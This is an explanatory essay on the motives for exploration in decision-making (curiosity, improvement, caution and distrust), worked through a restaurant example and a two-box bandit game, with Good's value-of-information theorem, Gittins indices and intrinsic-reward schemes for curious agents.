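# Why agents explore: curiosity, improvement, caution and distrust, and how trust in the environment decides among them

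## Exploration, and what it means to trust an environment

An agent explores when it chooses an option partly or wholly because its results are not well known, and exploits when it chooses the option that looks best on its present beliefs. Decision theorists, economists, psychologists and biologists all study the trade-off between the two, often by asking how much an agent should explore or how much it does. An agent can explore out of curiosity, in the hope of choosing better later, to check for danger, or because it doubts that things are still as they were. Which of these motives can lead it to explore depends a good deal on what it believes about its surroundings.

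The usual illustration of exploration is choosing a restaurant. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, describe a newcomer to a city who finds a favourite restaurant after some trial and error, and must then choose between returning to it and continuing to search. A newcomer who searches too little may never find a better restaurant, but searching too much means giving up dependable meals. Suppose the diner has had good Friday dinners at one restaurant for a year, then walks past it to try another across the street for the first time.

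### Four reasons for one dinner

The diner may just want to know what the new place is like, or may hope to eat better on later Fridays. A more careful person might want to check that the new place is a safe fallback in case the regular one closes. And someone who has noticed smaller portions and a new cook may suspect that the regular place is declining, and no longer assume that tonight's dinner will be like last month's.

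Some switches are not exploration. *Customer Restaurant Choice* describes diners who seek variety because repetition bores them. A diner who is tired of noodles and goes to a steakhouse they already know well learns nothing there and isn't trying to. Switching out of suspicion can also fail to count as exploration. If the diner thinks badly enough of the old restaurant, they expect a better dinner tonight at the new one, and going there for that reason is exploitation. It becomes exploration when they go partly because the place is unfamiliar and a meal there would help them decide where to eat next week.

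Curiosity differs from the diner's other reasons for exploring in that it is, as Haziza defines it in *Curious to know*, a desire to come to know something for its own sake. In one of Haziza's examples, someone who needs medicine wants to know whether the nearest pharmacy is open, but may not be curious about it at all. In another, an employee wants to know how many stairs a building has only because their boss wants a count. Haziza allows that someone might want to know something both for its own sake and for what it brings, so a diner can be curious about the new restaurant and also hope to profit from it.

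A diner might try a new restaurant in the hope of better Friday dinners, to check that it would do as a fallback, or because they suspect their usual one has declined. In all three cases, they want to learn about the restaurants in order to eat well. The cases differ mostly in what the diner believes about how good the new restaurant might be, how long the usual one will last, and how good the usual one's food is now.

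The term "intrinsic" has more than one meaning. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) discuss a proposal to call a thing's value "final" when people value it as an end, and to keep "intrinsic" for value that depends on the thing's internal properties. Work on learning and behaviour uses "intrinsic reward" more loosely, for a payoff that an agent gets from novelty, surprise or learning itself, regardless of what else follows. The looser sense is the relevant one for exploration.

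The list of four motives is not exhaustive. *Individual differences in information-seeking* reports an experiment in which 80 people's desire for a piece of information rose independently with how useful they thought it was, how much better they expected it to make them feel, and how often they already thought about the subject. Wanting information is different from acting to explore, such as by trying an unfamiliar restaurant, but the result is a good reason to expect motives to add up within one person.

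### The vocabulary of choice

An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal or a program. An option is something the agent could choose, and the environment is everything outside the agent that helps determine what each option yields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines preferring one option to another as considering it more desirable or choice-worthy.

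The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome given that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Taking an umbrella guarantees a dry but encumbered walk, with utility 5. Leaving it behind has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities were instead 2 for getting wet, 4 for the encumbered walk and 8 for a dry walk without the umbrella, leaving it behind would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. The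 walker should then leave the umbrella, even though the chance of rain and the ranking of the outcomes are the same.

Decision theorists often read these probabilities as the agent's degrees of belief. The prior is the set of probabilities an agent has before an observation, and the posterior is the set it has afterwards. In the experiment reported in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people turned over cards, one at a time, from decks with unknown proportions of two colours. An ideal observer starts by treating any proportion as possible for each deck. One orange card makes higher proportions of orange somewhat more probable, and a long run of cards narrows the range of likely proportions considerably. Each posterior serves as the prior for the next card.

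The horizon is the number of remaining choices in which the agent could use what it learns. A diner eating out on Friday before moving away on Saturday can't use what they learn on later Fridays in town, so improvement gives them no reason to try something new, though curiosity still might. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) varied how many choices people had left in their Horizon task.

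### Four kinds of trust

Exploring makes sense only given certain beliefs. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation on styles of decision-making in video games, argues that exploration has a rational basis only if the agent believes that something unknown and better exists. This is slightly too strong even for the diner who hopes for better Fridays, who needs only a fair chance of something better. It does not fit the other diners at all, since a curious one can go expecting a mediocre dinner, and one who wants a fallback needs only a restaurant that will serve them.

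*Musings on Exploration*, a forum post on decision theory, sets out different conditions. The agent should believe that the act will not lead into a trap, an outcome where it can never recover the value it lost. The post gives flying downward when already near the ground as one example of an experiment to avoid. The agent should also believe that the act will reveal something that improves its later choices enough to make up for the immediate loss before the horizon.

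These conditions fall into four beliefs, which together make up trust in the environment. Safety is the belief that one can undo mistakes. Honesty is the belief that observations are a fair guide to the environment. Stability is the belief that what one learns stays true, and promise is the belief that untried options may be worth having and respond to action. This division is new to this report. It organizes a scattered literature and is not an established classification.

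Adélie penguins, in an example from Morishita and Suzuki, illustrate the role of safety. They wait at the water until one bird has gone in, and follow if no predator appears. The water may hold plenty of fish, but the first bird to dive risks being killed, and later dives can't make up for that.

A diner reading online reviews has to decide which reviewers are honest. In an experiment, Morishita and Suzuki found that people preferred to learn from partners who explored less, even though partners who explore more generate more new information. They suggest that consistent choices look reliable.

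A year of good dinners at a familiar restaurant is evidence about tonight's dinner only if the kitchen has been fairly stable, and a change of chef can make the whole record out of date. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* makes the general point that an agent that only exploits will never adapt to changes in its environment.

A diner who tries an unfamiliar restaurant in a town famous for its food has the town's promise in mind. In *Exploration in the wild*, Schulz, Bhui and colleagues analysed 1,613,967 orders by 195,333 customers of a food delivery service. Customers explored in line with their uncertainty about restaurants, and adjusted how much they explored to the average restaurant quality in their city. Promise also concerns effort. For one questionnaire item in *World Beliefs Moderate the Effects of Trauma and Severe Illness*,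 people rate how much they agree that it is possible to improve basically anything significantly.

Psychologists who measure beliefs about the world divide them differently. Clifton (2020), in *Testing If Primal World Beliefs Reflect Experiences*, uses 26 "primal world beliefs", such as that the world is safe, abundant or just. Janoff-Bulman's older scheme, summarised in *World assumptions and their role when facing trauma in urban Sierra Leone*, has three groups: the benevolence of the world and its people, the world's meaningfulness (including how far people control what happens to them), and the worth of the self. Clifton's "safe" and "abundant" are similar to safety and promise. But these beliefs are about the world as a whole, and someone who thinks well of the world can still think badly of a particular restaurant.

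Clifton's figures also bear on where trust comes from. In a sample of 524 Americans, growing up poor had almost no correlation with seeing the world as less abundant (r = −0.07), and women saw the world as about as dangerous as men did (r = 0.01). This is only tentative evidence, because it comes from one sample and a preliminary questionnaire, and the researchers had not registered the hypotheses in advance. If it holds up, general trust is more like a prior that people bring to their experience than a record of that experience, and two agents with the same history could explore differently.

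### Why doubt can push either way

Distrust can make an agent explore less or more, depending on what it doubts. An untried option is less attractive if the agent doubts it will be safe or good. For example, a diner has less reason to try a new restaurant if it may poison its customers, or if the town may have no good restaurants left to find. But a diner who suspects that their usual restaurant is getting worse has more reason to try another. An agent may also doubt that what it learns will be useful later. If tonight's dinner is no guide to next week's, the diner gains little by sampling it.

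Losing trust in an environment's safety or promise therefore tends to reduce exploration. Losing trust in its stability can increase or reduce exploration. If a diner believes the old restaurant may have changed, old knowledge is worth less and fresh knowledge is worth more. But if the diner believes every restaurant changes every week, fresh knowledge becomes worthless almost as soon as the diner has it. Losing trust in the environment's honesty also has mixed effects, because a diner who stops believing the reviews has less reason to act on them but more reason to go and taste the food.

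Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, found one influence toward exploring and one against it in the same 62 people. Participants chose repeatedly among six options, three blue and three red. Each option could pay a small sum, cost the same sum, or do neither. Options that were profitable on average could become losing ones without notice, and vice versa. The chance of this on any trial was 1 in 16 for the blue options and 1 in 4 for the red.

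The researchers then compared formulas for predicting the choices. One subtracted a penalty from an option's estimated value according to how uncertain that estimate was. Another responded to signs that the odds for a colour had probably just changed suddenly, by lowering the value of the option of that colour the participant was using and raising the values of the others of that colour. This change formula predicted choices better than the uncertainty formula for 95% of participants, and combining the two did better still for 82%. So people were drawn to other options when the odds seemed to have changed, even though they were generally put off by options they were uncertain about.

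Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts call the attraction curiosity and the aversion cautiousness. By Haziza's standard, "curiosity" is the wrong word, because the motive they describe treats knowledge as a means: agents want to learn faster because learning may lead to new rewards. Their formula also lowers the value of the current option, so part of what it captures may be agents leaving an option that seems to have become worse. They also suggest that the motive to learn is probably weaker in constantly changing environments, because learning brings little benefit there.

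### Caution and distrust

Caution is concern about how bad an outcome could be, while distrust is doubt that the environment is as it appears. They are easy to confuse because both can stop an agent from exploring.

Haziza discusses a case from the philosopher Jane Friedman in which someone learns that knowing the contents of a box will kill them at once. The person may be very curious and still leave the box shut. They do so because they believe the warning completely, not out of distrust.

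Kadane (1992), in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, describes the reverse. Many people would rather bet on an urn whose mix of colours they know than on one whose mix they don't, whichever colour wins, which looks inconsistent with expected utility. Kadane explains this preference by noting that the person offering the bets may be acting strategically. Anyone who gives that some probability can favour the known urn and still maximise expected utility, and this doesn't depend on the size of the loss. The argument shows that suspicion would be enough to produce the preference, but not that suspicion is people's actual reason for it.

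In the umbrella example, caution affects the choice through the utilities, while distrust affects it through the probabilities. A walker may take the umbrella because getting soaked would be dreadful, or because the forecaster has been wrong all week. Caution and distrust therefore need different remedies. A promise of a full refund helps a cautious diner, at least if the diner believes it, but a distrustful diner wants an independent witness.

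People sometimes hold back from exploring even when they don't fear a loss or distrust the environment. In the card experiment, no card carried a loss, and the 194 participants had no evident reason to suspect the decks. They mostly chose to learn about whichever table of decks they were less sure of. But on about a fifth of trials they knew very little about both tables on offer, and then they chose the one they knew better. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* attributes this pattern to the mental effort of exploring.

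### Two boxes

A small example lets us vary these beliefs one at a time. In each of two rounds, an agent opens one of two boxes, and it wants the largest total payoff. The known box always pays 0.5. The unknown box pays 1 with some fixed chance and otherwise pays 0. The agent does not know this chance and initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each round, it sees what the box it opened paid. The payoffs are utilities, so the agent values a sure 0.5 as much as an even chance of 1 or 0.

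The unknown box also has an average reward of 0.5 under the prior. The two boxes would be equally good in a single round, so any reason to prefer one in the first round has to come from the second round.

The rules build in every kind of trust. If the agent gets a zero in the first round, it loses only that round's payoff and still plays the second. It sees the payoff the box actually gave. The box's chance of paying stays the same between rounds and is as likely to be above one half as below. One could drop any of these assumptions: a zero might end the game, the display might be false, somebody might swap the box between rounds, or the agent might have reason to think that most such boxes pay badly. The payoffs also include no reward for learning what the unknown box does. To make the agent curious in Haziza's sense, one would have to add that reward and keep it even in the last round,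 when the agent can no longer use what it learns.

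## Exploring to make better choices later

An agent that cares only about its total reward should open the unknown box first. Both boxes give 0.5 on average in that round, so the agent loses no expected reward by exploring. Half the time, the unknown box gives a reward, and the agent raises its estimate of the box's chance of doing so from 1/2 to 2/3 and opens it again. The other half of the time, the box gives nothing, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the agent goes back to the known box for a sure 0.5. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* gives the general rule that after s successes and f failures, the expected chance of success is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

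The second round is therefore worth 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12 on average, and the two rounds together are worth 1/2 + 7/12 = 13/12. Opening the known box twice yields exactly 1. The value of information is the difference, 1/12.

All of this gain comes from the agent being able to choose its second box after seeing the first result. If it had to commit to the unknown box for both rounds, it would expect 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, no better than the known box. Its expected total is also 1 if it opens the known box first and the unknown box second, because it sees the unknown box's result too late to act on it.

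If there is a third round, a success in the first leaves two more openings worth 2/3 each, and a failure leaves two sure payments of 0.5. The expected total is 1/2 + 1/2 × 4/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/3, compared with 3/2 for always opening the known box. The table shows how much more the best strategy is expected to earn than always opening the known box.

| Rounds in the game | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
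| 2 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.258 |
| 5 | 0.350 |

If the agent knew the unknown box's exact chance from the start, it could take the better box in every round and would average 5/8 per round. So information about this box can never add more than 1/8 per round, however long the game lasts.

The example strongly suggests that exploration is only a means to higher utility. The agent gets no reward for learning itself, yet it explores, does so early, and gains more from exploring when it has longer to use the results. Its behavior here can be explained without assuming that it is also curious.

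### Good's theorem

The same reasoning applies well beyond boxes. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the short proof.

Suppose an agent has to choose one act, and can first make an observation that costs nothing. Let P(e) be the prior probability of each possible result e. Let U(a, e) be the expected utility of act a on the beliefs the agent would hold after seeing e. An agent that chooses without looking must use one act for every result, so the best it can expect is

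maxₐ Σₑ P(e) U(a, e).

(This is just the expected utility of the best act on present beliefs, because the posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is, average out to the prior.) An agent that looks first can use a different act for each result, and expects

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ U(a, e).

The second quantity, the average of the maxima, is at least as large as the first, the maximum of the averages. Whatever the result, an agent that looked can still choose the act that was best without looking, so its best choice is at least as good as that act. Since this is true for every result, it is also true on average.

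Looking before choosing improves the expected reward if there is some chance of a result that would make the original choice no longer the best one. Otherwise, looking adds nothing. In the two-box game, suppose the agent will choose only once but can first watch someone else open the unknown box. Without watching, its expected reward is 1/2 (the maximum of the averages), because both boxes average 1/2. If it watches first, its expected reward is 7/12 (the average of the maxima), as in the second round above.

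True information can lead to a worse result, so the theorem is less obvious than it may seem. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) describes someone who thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy outside. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy, which averages 7, so they would stay in. In fact it is windy. If they learn only that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10, and they go out and get 6 instead of 8. The theorem allows for this because it is about what they expect before they ask whether it is raining. That is an average of 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8, or about 9.3, against 8 for not asking, and it already includes the chance that they go out and find it windy.

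Pettigrew sets out the theorem's conditions. The observation must take no money, time or effort. Whatever the agent learns must be true, and the possible results must form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true in any situation the agent considers possible. The agent must plan to update by conditioning. For example, its new probability for rain after hearing a dry forecast must be the probability it already gave to rain supposing a dry forecast. It must then maximise expected utility. The agent must also face the same choice whether or not it looks. In the basic version, the agent's choice also can't affect which situation it is in.

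The proof uses the agent's own expectations, so the theorem shows that the agent should expect to benefit from the information, but not whether its prior is good. Several of the conditions also require the agent to trust the source of the information, and an agent that doubts these conditions hold can have good reason to decline free information.

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in the 1950s. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. You can work out its chance of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, or its chance given that fact and many others. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both figures are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer to base the bet on the second figure. Good answered that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility as acting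 on less.

John Maynard Keynes had already called a similar question "highly perplexing" in 1921, and Frank Ramsey had proved a result like Good's in a two-page note, *Weight or the value of knowledge*, that he never published. The philosopher Brian Skyrms came across it in Ramsey's papers at Cambridge in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a similar result in 1931. In one of her examples, a card lies face down and has a 3/13 chance of being a jack, queen or king. A closer look shows a mark on its back, and only 1/5 of marked cards are court cards. Hosiasson asked why people prefer the second figure. She answered with a series of bets in which someone with more information can always expect to gain at least as much as someone with less. Torsell found a few later writers who mention her paper, but none who discuss its connection with Good's proof. Pettigrew credits her with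 first publishing the account of the value of evidence on which all these results rest.

### The price of an unfamiliar option

Good's theorem covers free observations, and most exploration isn't free. Reading the menu in a restaurant's window takes almost no time, but eating there takes up a Friday evening the diner could have spent at their usual place.

Suppose the known box gives 0.55 instead of 0.5. Opening the unknown box first now gives the agent 0.05 less on average in the first round. Over two rounds it is still slightly better, because the expected total is 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0.55 ≈ 1.108, compared with 1.10 for opening the known box twice. The agent is indifferent between the two boxes in the first round when the known box gives 5/9, or about 0.556. So the unknown box, which gives 0.5 on average, is worth as much to this agent as a certain 0.556 in each round.

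The Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, is this indifference price for a game with no fixed end, where later payoffs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff counts for 0.9 of its value if it comes one round later and 0.81 if it comes two rounds later. The index of an unknown option is the sure payment per round that would leave an agent indifferent between taking that payment from the start and trying the unknown option first, with the right to switch to the payment at any time.

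Katehakis and Derman (1985) point out in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* that a discount factor can also represent uncertainty about when the game will end. A factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance after each round that the game ends. The index then depends on how long the agent can expect to keep using what it learns. For the unknown box, the index takes the following values.

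| Discount factor | Average length of the game | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 0.559 |
| 0.75 | 4 rounds | 0.621 |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 0.703 |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 0.870 |

The first three figures come from Katehakis and Derman, whose tables give total values. Their entry for a factor of 0.9 is 7.028. At that factor, a sure payment in every round is worth ten times its size in total, so the payment per round is 0.7028. Weber's table, which gives payments per round, has 0.7029. The last figure comes from Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, who give 0.8699.

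The first figure can be checked roughly by hand. Suppose the agent keeps opening the unknown box until the first failure. With a discount factor of 0.5, it can expect 0.773 discounted successes over 1.386 discounted openings, or 0.557 per opening. The index is the highest such ratio that any stopping rule achieves. Under the best rule, the agent keeps going after a failure that follows two or more successes, which raises the ratio to 0.559.

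Gittins and his colleague D. M. Jones proved in the 1970s that an agent facing many unknown options maximises its expected discounted payoff by working out this index for each option separately and always choosing the option with the highest index. The options have to be independent, and each has to stay as it is while the agent is not using it.

Weber argues for this by imagining an owner who charges the agent each time it opens a box. The charge for each box starts at its index, so an agent that stops at the right moment can just break even. When the results become bad enough that the agent would rather stop, the owner lowers the charge to the box's new index, which makes it just worth continuing. A box's charge therefore never rises. On these terms, no plan can expect payoffs worth more than the charges it pays. An agent that always opens the box with the highest charge breaks even exactly.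 It also pays the highest charges first, when discounting has reduced them least, so it pays as much in total as any plan could. Since its payoffs match its charges, no plan can expect higher payoffs.

The index can be higher for an option that has a lower expected success rate. Villar and colleagues compare two medical treatments at a discount factor of 0.99, both starting from the same prior as the unknown box. One has worked once in three tries, which gives it an expected success rate of 0.4, and the other has worked five times in ten, which gives it 0.5. The less tested treatment has the higher index, 0.673 against 0.650, so the next patient should get it. The researchers also computed an undiscounted index for trials of fixed length. Given the same results, the less tested treatment still has the higher index with 80 patients left to treat, but a very slightly lower one with 40. For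 the last patient, each treatment's index equals its expected success rate.

An agent that explores this way will sometimes be right to stop before it has found the better option. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the known box pays 0.5. After one failure, the unknown box's index is 0.5001, just high enough that the agent should try it again. After a second failure, the index falls to 0.380, and the agent goes back to the known box for good, because nothing it learns there could change its decision. There is still a 1 in 8 chance that the unknown box is better, but the agent never finds out, because it expects to lose more reward by testing that box further than it would gain.

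This difficulty arises in medicine. Clinical trials are the standard illustration of these models, but Villar and colleagues reported in 2015 that nobody had yet used one in an actual trial. In their simulations, rules based on the index gave more patients the better treatment but had much less statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference between treatments. A doctor who wants the best outcomes for the patients in the trial should stop testing a poor treatment sooner than a scientist who wants to know how poor it is.

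### Exploring at random

A cruder way to make an agent explore is to force it to occasionally take an action other than the one it thinks best. Some formal theories of decision include such "exploration steps" because, as *Musings on Exploration* explains, an agent that is certain it won't take some action can be wildly wrong about what the action would do and never discover the mistake.

The post argues that forced steps are a bad solution because they don't depend on what the agent has already learned. An agent that has seen the unknown box fail nine times in a row estimates a 1/11 chance that it will give a reward. If the known box gives 0.5, each further forced opening of the unknown box loses the agent about 0.41 on average, and it would have to keep accepting this loss even in the last round. In an environment with traps, an agent that never stops exploring at random is certain to fall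 into one eventually.

Exploration steps also give the agent two ways of deciding, because it maximises expected utility at every step except those. The post's author expects that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove the exploration steps, because it would estimate that it could do better without them. A commenter disagrees, arguing that an agent would keep the steps if it could see that they were useful. But an agent that keeps them for that reason is exploring because it expects the information to be useful, which is what the post recommends.

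Another problem for exploration steps is the Troll Bridge puzzle. Staying on one side of a bridge is worth 0.5 and crossing is worth 1, but a troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of 0, exactly when the agent crosses because of an exploration step. The agent only sees what happens when it crosses at random, so it concludes that crossing is a bad idea. The post's author thinks this is an unfair objection to exploration steps, since one could design a similar troll for almost any method of exploring. That seems right, but the puzzle also illustrates a more ordinary problem. The result of a forced, random trial is a good guide to taking the same action deliberately only if the environment doesn't respond to the agent's reasons.

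The post's alternative is to explore only when the expected benefit of the information outweighs what the agent gives up to get it. In the two-round game, opening the unknown box meets this condition as long as the known box yields less than 5/9. The post acknowledges a weakness in this approach: everything now depends on the prior. An agent that starts out nearly sure that any departure from its routine would be a disaster will never try one, so it will never find out that it was wrong. A forced exploratory step would at least have tested the belief.

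### When planning is too hard

The other main argument for cruder rules is that working out exactly how much information is worth can take too much computation. The agent has to consider every result it might see, what it would do next in each case, what it might see after that, and so on to the horizon. Villar and colleagues give a formula for the number of calculations, which comes to about 1.1 billion for three treatments and a horizon of 100 patients.

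The Gittins index reduces this to 4,851, and the number doesn't grow as one adds treatments. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, argues that the index is practical to compute for common kinds of reward, though people have often assumed otherwise. The method is to guess a guaranteed reward, work backwards from a distant round to see whether the unknown option beats it, and keep halving the range that must contain the index. For options that either succeed or fail, Edwards calculated the indices for 5,151 different records of successes and failures in just over four minutes.

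But the shortcut only works if the options are independent. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) calls this a strong assumption, and notes that the exact calculation otherwise has to cover a "potentially huge" set of possible states. Ordinary choices often violate this assumption. For example, a bad meal at one seafood restaurant may be a sign that the town gets poor fish, which would count against all the other seafood restaurants there.

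A comment on *Musings on Exploration* makes this point in defence of posterior sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random, favouring likelier ones, and acts as if it were true. The commenter believes an agent can do this in a reasonable time in some settings where exact planning is infeasible, though they aren't completely certain of the proof.

Posterior sampling is much better than exploring blindly, because the agent tries an option less often as evidence against it builds up. In the two-box game, it would open the unknown box half the time in the first round. If it did, it would open that box again three-quarters of the time after a success and a quarter of the time after a failure. Its expected total is 1 + 1/48, only a quarter of the gain available from exact planning. It does badly here because it ignores how many rounds remain. It may pass up the unknown box in the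 first round, when opening it sacrifices no expected reward and provides useful information. It may also open the box after a failure in the second, when no round remains in which to use the result. In a longer game, early results would matter more and these mistakes would have a smaller relative effect.

Another rule is to choose the option with the highest upper confidence bound, which is roughly the highest value the option could plausibly have. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that for options with normally distributed payoffs, the Gittins index approaches such a bound as the discount factor approaches 1. For a patient agent, then, being optimistic about unfamiliar options is close to the best possible plan. An agent that seems to like uncertainty for its own sake may only be using this optimism as a shortcut to that plan.

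### Whether a learner needs curiosity

*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, argues that a mind could explore purely as a means to its other goals. Soares is replying to people who assume that an artificial mind must be curious in order to learn. The post compares curiosity with survival. A machine told to fetch coffee has to avoid being hit by a truck. It could do this by fearing death, but it could also work out that being hit would stop it from fetching the coffee, and reject any plan that involves walking in front of a truck.

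Soares distinguishes three things that people call curiosity: something they enjoy and value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world, such as noticing a surprise and investigating until it makes sense. A mind that wants to achieve difficult things probably needs the behaviours, but it may not need the drive or value curiosity for its own sake.

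This is logically correct, and the agent with the two boxes is a small example. It cares only about the payoffs, yet it investigates the unfamiliar option, learns from the result and changes its plans.

A comment on the post adds a way to tell such an agent from a curious one. An agent that planned its learning perfectly might seem curious to a casual observer, but it would put no value on information in itself. It would ignore anything that couldn't improve its choices, even if a curious agent would look into it. The comment also says that curiosity is useful to a creature when the environment is new enough to offer something to learn, but predictable enough for the lessons to be worth having. The creature must also remember what it learns, be able to act on it, and live long enough to gain more from learning than it gave up to learn. Much the same conditions make information valuable to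 a planner. If curiosity evolved because it was useful, we would expect it to be strongest where a planner would also explore the most, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

Another commenter on the post is not persuaded. They agree that a superintelligent mind could plan its way to curious behaviour, "but how do you get there?" The agent with the two boxes already knows that there are two boxes, what rewards each could give and how many rounds are left, and it has a prior over the unknown box's chances. A newborn animal or an untrained machine has nothing like this. It can't work out how much a piece of information would be worth, because it doesn't yet know what it might do with the information. A drive that rewards learning directly, one form of intrinsic reward, would get it to build the knowledge and skills that planning requires.

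This does not refute Soares, whose claim was about what a capable mind needs, not how it became capable. Nor does it show that a drive is the only way to get started. According to the long comment, artificial agents can pool their experience, learn from records of human behaviour, or practise in simulations, and even choosing at random every so often works surprisingly well for them. That partly answers the objection in *Musings on Exploration*, since a random mistake in a simulation does no lasting harm. A young animal has fewer alternatives, because it has only one body and one life and can't copy another animal's knowledge directly into its brain. The reply is therefore more convincing about animals, including humans, than about machines. An animal might have to want knowledge for its own sake for some time before it could tell which knowledge would be useful.

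## Exploring because knowledge is wanted for itself

An agent that explores only to choose better later has no interest in things it can't use, but people often do. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, describe someone reading a novel who comes across a splash of dark fluid on the wall of a neat room and keeps reading to find out how it got there. The answer won't help the reader choose anything. It is simpler to suppose that people want some knowledge for its own sake, and will give up other things to get it, than that the reader is practising a skill that will be useful one day. The second explanation would need a similar story for every piece of gossip and every documentary about deep-sea fish.

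A curious agent of this kind has two sources of value. For each option, it adds up

expected payoff + w × expected intrinsic reward.

The weight w is how much ordinary payoff the agent would give up for one unit of intrinsic reward, and it is 0 for a pure improver. The expected payoff includes whatever the agent can gain later by using what it learns, so a curious agent can also explore to improve.

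Suppose the known box gives 0.55 and one round remains. The unknown box gives 0.5 on average, so an agent that opens it loses 0.05 on average and has no later round to use what it learns. A pure improver keeps the known box. An agent that values satisfying its curiosity about the unknown box at more than 0.05 opens it, and this is not a mistake, because it wants the knowledge more than the payoff it gives up. With two rounds left, even the improver would open the unknown box, so the two agents behave differently only in the last round.

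### What the agent gets the reward for

Researchers who build curious machines or model curious people have proposed several intrinsic rewards. The simplest is novelty, which *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) defines by how rarely the agent has been in a situation before. An agent that wanted only novelty would keep opening whichever of the two boxes it had opened less often, even though it could learn nothing from the known one. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (Dubey and Griffiths, 2017) points out that a new thing may contain no useful information, and that an agent that follows novelty alone can get stuck in situations where it can't learn.

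Another candidate is surprise, which is high when the agent gave a low probability to what it then saw. A third is information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The two are easy to confuse because they usually occur together at first. Once the agent has learned what there is to learn, random events can still surprise it without changing its beliefs.

Suppose the unknown box actually pays half the time, and the agent's results so far have been evenly split. The table shows, in bits, what the agent can expect from opening the box once more. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss.

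| Openings so far | Expected surprise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.007 |

Nobody can predict a fair coin, so its results stay surprising even when the agent has almost nothing left to learn from them. In the last round, an agent that values one bit of information at 0.5 would give up 0.05 for its first look at the box, because that look is worth about 0.14 to it. After ten evenly split results, another look is worth only 0.029, so it would choose the known box. An agent that put the same weight on surprise would still give up 0.05, however often it had opened the box.

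Agents that seek surprise stay attracted to randomness, and so do agents that seek novelty if the randomness keeps producing things they have rarely seen. Machine-learning researchers call this the noisy TV problem, as Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. Agents that seek information gain eventually lose interest in the randomness.

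A fourth candidate, learning progress, also keeps an agent from being drawn to noise. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) measures it as the fall in prediction error from one trial to the next. An agent can't get better at predicting the static on a television, so it gets no reward for watching.

But this measure can miss real learning. If the unknown box pays half the time, the agent's average error is 0.5 whatever it guesses, so its predictions never improve, even as it learns that the box's chance of paying is one half. Dubey and Griffiths add that an agent facing only tasks that are too difficult would not be curious about anything. The agent also has no record of progress on a task until it has tried it, so something else has to prompt the first try.

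Ady and colleagues object more generally that these rewards leave out something important about human curiosity. A curious person usually wants a particular piece of information, and their curiosity about it ends when they get it. Someone who has finished a good novel doesn't reread it to find out what happens, but goes back to the bookshop for another. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne distinguished exploring to learn something specific from exploring to relieve boredom, and thought the motives for the second were quite different from curiosity. A reward for novelty could describe either kind of exploration. By Haziza's definition, a bored person looking for stimulation isn't curious.

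### An agent that wants only knowledge

An agent with no other goal is the purest case of wanting knowledge for itself. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed one whose purpose is to explore its world completely. Orseau meant it as an alternative to AIXI, a theoretical reward-maximising agent that no real computer could run exactly.

The agent in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* starts with a list of every environment that a computer program could produce, each with a prior weight. As it acts and observes, it crosses out the environments that don't fit its history. Its utility is −ρ(h), measured at some distant time, where ρ(h) is the total weight of the environments that still fit history h. It therefore chooses the actions that it expects will rule out the most weight.

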